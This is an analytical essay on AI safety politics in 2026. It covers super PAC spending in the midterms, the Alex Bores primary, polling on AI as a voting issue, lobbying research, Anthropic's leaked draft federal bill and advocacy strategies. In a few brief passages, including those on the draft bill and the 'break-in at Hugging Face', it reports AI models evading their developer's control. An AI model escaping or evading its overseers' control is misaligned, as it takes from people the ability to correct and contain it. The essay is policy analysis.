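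The results are weak evidence that voters punished the industry and rewarded its critics. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and as Gage warns, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing. Public First backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, but its results split almost entirely by party. Four of its Democrats won and four of its Republicans lost, and the only exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future and Public First reversed their usual roles, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim 11 wins from 11 attempts, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they beat ten people, nine of them Republicans.

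The adverts make it harder still, since some had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One recommended a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a House seat with Public First's support. His win matters for legislation whether or not that support caused it.

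### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks of $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries nationwide. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

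Leading the Future may have kept Bores, a well-informed opponent, out of Congress, but it did not get a friendlier member. There is no way to know whether he would have won the primary without its adverts. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and lost. This roughly fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that resources explain little about who wins.

The attack may have been meant mainly to warn other legislators against sponsoring AI bills. If so, there is little sign it worked. Within five weeks of the primary, the governor of Illinois had signed a stricter law than New York's, and six members of the House had put their names to the FRONTIER Act. A successful warning would be hard to detect, though, because bills that legislators are afraid to introduce leave no record. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores has since argued that the money drew more attention to AI as a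 political issue. A losing candidate has reason to say that, but Leading the Future seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it spent only about $10 million on the general election and finished with more than $20 million unspent. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Support is broad, but few people vote on it

Two polls from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage.

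Both can be right, because the first question allowed only one answer and suggested none, while the second named the subject and let voters call any number of other things major factors too. The second question also combined AI with data centres, which people blame for their electricity bills. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the same exit polls cared most about the economy. For many people, AI is probably part of that worry.

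Opposition to data centres is broad. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building them nearby, and voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. But nationally, fewer than five in 1,000 voters would name AI as the issue that decides their vote, so a politician who ignores the opposition may lose very few votes. This is why advocates can have a large majority behind them in the polls and still have little electoral leverage over a senator.

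Disliking data centres is also very different from wanting the government to test frontier models. The poll on the extinction statement was more relevant, but it dates from July 2023. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. They may have, but a vote against a data centre in Ohio doesn't show what the voter thinks about outside audits.

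Politicians did act as if AI could win votes. Democrats ran adverts against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The 0.5% figure supports Hashim's view. But many members of Congress now believe that AI is a winning issue, and that belief may matter more than AI's actual effect on the election.

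### What the midterms changed

By mid-November, Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and set the schedule in both chambers. Speaker Mike Johnson will lose the power to keep AI bills off the House floor.

With 55 seats, Democrats still need five Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and they need President Trump's signature. In the invented example of a bill with an even chance at each of six steps, the probability of it becoming law was 1.6%. If the new majority raises the chance of success to 90% at four of those steps (the chair, the committee, the House vote and agreement between the chambers) and the other two stay at 50%, the probability rises to about 16%.

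Hashim is much more optimistic, and predicts that a bill tougher than the original FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. With so large a majority, Democrats have less need to compromise. Republicans who have just watched their party lose badly may be readier to defy Trump, members of both parties have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs, and the companies are softening their opposition. Most of this is plausible. The main doubt is whether Trump would sign the bill, since he dismissed the danger in September. Hashim thinks the defeat could change his mind. If it doesn't, overriding a veto would take about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators, and so far only one Republican backs any of the main bills.

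The majority may also split over AI policy. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrat won, and that they agree little about AI policy. A member who ran against data centres might want a moratorium on building them far more than a licensing system for models.

WilmerHale, a law firm, also expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, but it is most confident about investigations. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 votes or the president's consent. The firm expects them to ask how companies test and monitor their models, what they gave towards the White House ballroom, and how the government's AI institute (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) has changed. WilmerHale sells advice to companies under investigation, so it has some reason to stress the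 danger, but Congress would have to do much less to prove it right than to prove Hashim right. The firm also tells clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress. The six companies that signed Trump's safety accord could now be questioned under oath about any promises they break.

Subpoenas might also settle some of the questions about influence that published records can't.

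### Influence between elections

Companies can shape a law without winning elections, but the public record of their lobbying is thin. American organisations that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports that list their total lobbying spending, the subjects they lobbied on and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the legislators they met or divide the total by subject, so a company that lobbies on tax, cloud contracts and AI reports one sum for all three. The reports also leave out most of what a company spends on advertising, think tanks and academic research, and charities can choose a definition of lobbying from tax law that differs from the one companies use. Any single figure for "AI lobbying" is therefore an estimate, and comparing a company's total with a safety group's can overstate or understate the difference.

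For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also the hardest of these to find in disclosure forms. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts show how often experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works.

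The fourth channel, information, is easier to measure. Anyone can send a comment when a federal agency considers a rule or asks for advice. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. It examined 2,664 comments, each at least two pages long, submitted to 40 federal consultations on AI. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation. The study estimated that in a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

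Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. But trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and companies may leave the detailed work to them. The study also can't show whether officials paid attention to the comments. Earlier research that it reviews found that businesses have more influence than others on final rules, and that agencies leave the rule unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they cite a comment. Companies may therefore not need to cite sources to have influence, if officials already want their views.

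The researchers seem too generous when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source. The study didn't record what position each comment took, and an advocate can find nine sources that all support the same position. Self-citation is another reason for caution, because 38 organisations produced 55% of all citations to their own work, and 13 of those organisations were civil society groups, compared with 10 businesses.

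### Are safety advocates a lobby too?

Critics have accused safety advocates of being a donor-funded lobby at least since RAND's part in Biden's executive order became public. The description fits their funding. Anthropic's $40 million makes one of the largest AI developers a main funder of the political campaign for AI safety, and Campaign Legal Center counts its donations as part of the same "influence operation" as OpenAI's and Andreessen Horowitz's. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. This restricts election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for other work can put more of its other donations into campaigns.

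Donors decide which arguments get staff. If the people with money worry about loss of control, congressional offices will have more specialists on that than on discrimination, whichever is the greater harm. The usual reply is that a donor can't make an argument true or false, and that nearly every organisation in Washington has donors. Both points are correct, but they don't address this effect on staffing.

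Advocates don't always do what their funders want. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in the autumn of 2026, many of them called it too weak. People at the same company also fund opposing sides. OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees gave to a group allied with Public First.

The other accusation is that safety rules protect big companies from small ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this could happen unintentionally, when lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that such capture need not be corrupt. It also predicts that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, would pressure a central AI regulator.

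The laws passed so far don't fit the accusation that safety rules protect large companies very well. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and few European start-ups reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the rules did protect large companies, it would be odd for Meta to refuse the EU's code and for OpenAI's president to pay for a campaign against state laws. A licence for every advanced model, as in the MONITOR Act, would be a more serious barrier to new competitors.

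But a rule can help one large company and hurt its competitors. Anthropic already does much of what the state laws require, so those laws burden it little and may burden its rivals more. Its support for them is therefore weak evidence that it puts safety first. The SAFE AI Act would be a better test, because government evaluators inside the company and limits on capability growth would heavily burden Anthropic too.

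## Do broad coalitions and modest demands get further?

AI safety advocates disagree on at least four points of method. Some want allies from every cause that distrusts technology companies, while others fear that a wide coalition will ask only for what its least interested member can accept. Some ask for transparency rules, which three American states have passed, while others ask for a ban on superintelligence, which no jurisdiction has passed. Some talk mainly about extinction, others about lost jobs and harm to children. Some work closely with AI companies, which others treat as the main opponent.

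Advocates can make bold demands and still work in broad coalitions. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants a prohibition on superintelligence and also signs joint letters with consumer groups.

### Twenty organisations and three demands

On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate leaders of both parties. Five people also signed as individuals, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Alex Bores.

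| Kind of group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumers and technology policy | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
| Children and young people | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
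| Elections and government reform | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Economic and progressive campaigns | Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action |
| Veterans | Common Defense |
| Conservative family policy | Institute for Family Studies |

The signatories agreed on three minimum terms for any federal law: the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards; independent evaluation should be compulsory; and Congress should set a floor, leaving states free to pass stronger laws. They said whistleblowers and children's chatbots also deserved attention, but left both out of the minimum. Common Sense Media signed the letter even though it works mainly on children's issues.

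A broad coalition did not weaken the message here. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies both signed a warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The strength of the message may depend on who writes the first draft. Organisations sent 1,534 of their own submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance in 2026. About 7% raised loss of control and about nine (0.6%) discussed extinction or human disempowerment, according to counts that used AI to sort the texts.

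The coalition was less balanced politically. Republicans controlled the Senate, but the Institute for Family Studies is the only signatory whose main work is conservative social policy. Signing a letter also requires little commitment. A bill that gave child safety groups everything they wanted and the others nothing would test the coalition more, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to that on preemption.

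The three main bills of December 2026 contain most of what the signatories asked for.

| Minimum term | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding safety standards | No | Yes, as conditions for a licence | Yes |
| Independent evaluation is compulsory | Yes | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators |
| Stronger state laws survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

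The change on state laws is the most striking, because the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden the strongest ones. But the letter may not have caused it, since Democrats won the midterm elections between the letter and the revision, and ARI had been attacking preemption since June. "Floor" is also the ordinary legal word for this arrangement, so its appearance in both the letter and Trahan's outline is weak evidence of influence. The revised FRONTIER Act still leaves out the signatories' first request, which was for standards set by government.

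### Anthropic's draft bill

A month after the letter, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was a good test of what advocates get from working with companies, because Anthropic had endorsed California's law and helped fund Public First. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had called for "more serious and binding regulation" and said that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

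Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) sets out the procedure:

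1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examines the company and its models. The company may pay the evaluator if the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency or official may suspend it.

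The 72 hours run from the end of the assessment. If an evaluator found something alarming in the first week of a six-week assessment, the deadline for reporting it would not come until after the sixth.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold was. The models had evaded their developer's control, but nobody died and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. To block those models, the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

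Hashim reports that the judge would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law, because it stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

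Advocates had a second objection, to the evaluators. They could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard to meet. Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could not have written standards later, and the draft overrode state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. The draft therefore failed the first and third terms of the September letter, and met the second only on paper. (Hashim did prefer it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.)

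The company first defended the text. A spokesperson said that it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Then Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the answer with objections. Cimino made three main points:

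- Some members of Congress won't pass a law that doesn't limit regulation at some level, so a realistic proposal has to deal with preemption.
- The power to halt a model is open to abuse, so a court should check it, as courts do with urgent workplace or chemical hazards.
- The damage threshold comes from California law.

The third point is accurate but misleading. In California, the figures help define the risks that a company must write about in its safety framework. In Anthropic's draft, they limited when the government could act. A high threshold does much more harm in Anthropic's draft, because a company can easily describe a remote danger, but an official who has to wait until 50 deaths are imminent may act too late.

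The second point is stronger than the critics allowed. The Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw one model, Fable 5, by what Mowshowitz calls "terrible ad hoc" means, so the company has reason to want a judge involved. But Mowshowitz replies that American workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order without warning the employer, and argue about it afterwards. If the draft had worked this way, it would have protected Anthropic from abuse without delaying action to protect the public.

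Public criticism changed the company's position fairly quickly. By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it admitted was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026)). Cimino said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. Cimino offered only more discussion on the threshold and the courts. In December Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes. He said he had not read the text, and that the team had gone beyond its task after congressional offices asked for wording (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)).

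Some advocates had predicted something like this. They argued that a frontier AI company needs enormous investment and its investors want a return, so it will support rules only up to the point where they threaten its business. Anthropic's record fits this reasonably well. In 2024 it asked California to base SB 1047 on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a passage quoted under *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. In both cases it preferred rules that let the company decide whether to release a model.

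Still, SB 53 is law, and Anthropic's support helped. Companies seem to be useful allies for rules close to their existing practice and unreliable ones for rules that go further. They can also delay legislation. Newsquawk (2026) relays a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is right, disagreements with one company delayed a bill backed by senators who between them controlled the timetable and the committee.

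### Extinction or jobs?

The best experiment on what moves the public comes from Social Change Lab, a British research group. In its pre-registered randomised trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Of the eleven harms, environmental damage scored highest on the index, at 100, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38.

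These scores are better at showing the order than the size of the gaps, so they don't mean that extinction moved only a seventh as many people. But willingness was not just talk, since more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The result also fits what people do outside experiments. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. (Signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, so the comparison flatters the data centre campaign.)

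Concern about extinction may also be hard to sustain. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that the share worried about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even though advocates were talking about it more. The share may have fallen because millions of people started using chatbots during that time and came to no obvious harm, rather than because the message failed. The survey also came before the break-ins of summer 2026.

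Talk of extinction from AI does not appear to distract people from harms that are already happening, although critics have said since 2023 that it does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that randomly assigned headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern.

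This is good evidence about readers, but the critics' complaint is partly about institutions, and experiments on headlines can't detect one issue crowding out another there. A reader can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can fit both into one bill. When experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, for example, they kept loss of control on the list of compulsory risks and dropped large-scale discrimination.

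These studies also don't show what to tell a minister. Nobody has run a randomised trial of how officials respond to the warning that humans could lose control of AI. The British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing may already have been receptive, but they had also heard the whole argument from someone who could answer questions, whereas survey respondents read only a paragraph. An advocate could sensibly lead with jobs or children in a petition and with loss of control when meeting a minister, provided neither audience would feel deceived on hearing the other version.

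### Three strategies and their records

Whittlestone argues for modest proposals when a government isn't interested in AI safety. Advocates can look for measures that reduce risk and also serve ministers' existing goals. Ministers who care about growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. A better government team for tracking AI would help with industrial policy as well as safety, and preparing for a large cyberattack would appeal to any government. Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be real, because integrity matters in policy advocacy and nobody should pass off a safety measure as something else.

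Modest proposals have the best record of becoming law. California, New York and Illinois passed rules that large developers could accept, and South Korea put light safety duties into a law that mainly promoted its industry. Britain's institute survived a change of government. But the approach can fail, as it did in Japan, where the law suited the government's aims so well that it put hardly any duties on developers. It is also unclear whether advocates should begin with the modest version. Wiener and Bores both asked for more than they got, and nobody knows how much of the final text would have survived negotiation if they had proposed it at the start.

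A second school thinks advocates should endorse a bill only once it has sponsors from both parties. Its supporters say Biden's executive order turned Republicans from fairly neutral on the subject to hostile. They add that the order would have reduced the danger only slightly, which did not justify antagonizing half of Congress. Defenders of the order reply that Congress was not going to act and that time was short.

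The hostility seems to have been shallower than either side feared. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). But a partner from the other party isn't always available. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who joined him, wrote that she was moved by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks, according to the legal research group LawAI. If Obernolte had refused to draft anything until then, she would have had no bill to join.

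How much bipartisan sponsorship helps depends on the legislature. Sponsors from both parties are almost a requirement in the Senate, but the FRONTIER Act had them and still did not reach the House floor. In the states that passed laws, Democrats could have acted alone, though most Republicans in Illinois and New York joined them in the final votes.

The third group of advocates thinks that both of the others start too late. They argue that most ministers have never heard anyone explain the risk properly and so have no reason to want a remedy. In their view, an advocate who leaves extinction out of the briefing confirms the impression that nobody serious believes in it. They think the priority is to repeat the plain argument to several hundred people in power. The 39 members of Congress are an encouraging sign, up from a handful in early 2023, but they are only about 7% of the total.

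Plain warnings have produced signatures, debates and hearings, but no binding rule so far. Their supporters would say the benefit comes later, when an incident happens and officials already understand what it means. Ted Lieu is a fair example, since he was already worried about extinction when the break-in at Hugging Face happened, but he is only one congressman. The strategy also risks the loss of credibility that Leicht described, though that risk is probably lower after the summer of 2026.

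### Did bold demands help moderate ones?

In the environmental research, institutional activity was associated with more laws only when protest was also high, which suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable. AI safety advocates have made several bold demands, and smaller measures followed some of them.

| Bold demand | What officials did next | Was it already under way? |
|---|---|---|
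| A six-month pause in training, 2023 | Members of the European Parliament promised rules for foundation models | Partly, since drafts dated from 2022 |
| SB 1047's limits on release, 2024 | California passed SB 53's transparency rules | No, the expert group came out of the veto |
| Ways to slow automated AI research, 2026 | Members of Congress proposed tracking it, and later limiting it | No earlier bill is known |
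| A British ban on superintelligence, 2026 | The government refused | It had promised a narrower bill in 2024 and not delivered it |

California is the strongest case. It shows that an ambitious bill can prepare the way for a smaller one, but SB 1047 was far from a ban, so the case isn't evidence that demands for prohibition help. The members of the European Parliament who responded directly to the pause letter also distanced themselves from its tone. The letter may have helped them look moderate, or it may have made their position harder to defend. Nobody has compared these cases with similar ones in which advocates asked only for moderate rules.

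Weak proposals can lead legislators to aim for less. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic's draft would serve as an "anchor", since a senator could reasonably assume that a company known for safety was asking for as much as safety required. The December bills were much stricter than the draft. The advocates' quick, public anger may have helped, because it meant no one could present the draft as their view, although the Democrats' victory would probably have been enough on its own.

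In Britain, the call for a ban has not yet helped the moderate demand. Ministers could reject the ban without addressing the binding rules that Labour had promised. ControlAI's bill still had no MP to introduce it, so a minister who wanted to seem reasonable had nothing in Parliament to accept instead. In California, by contrast, Wiener had a smaller bill to offer Newsom within months of the veto.
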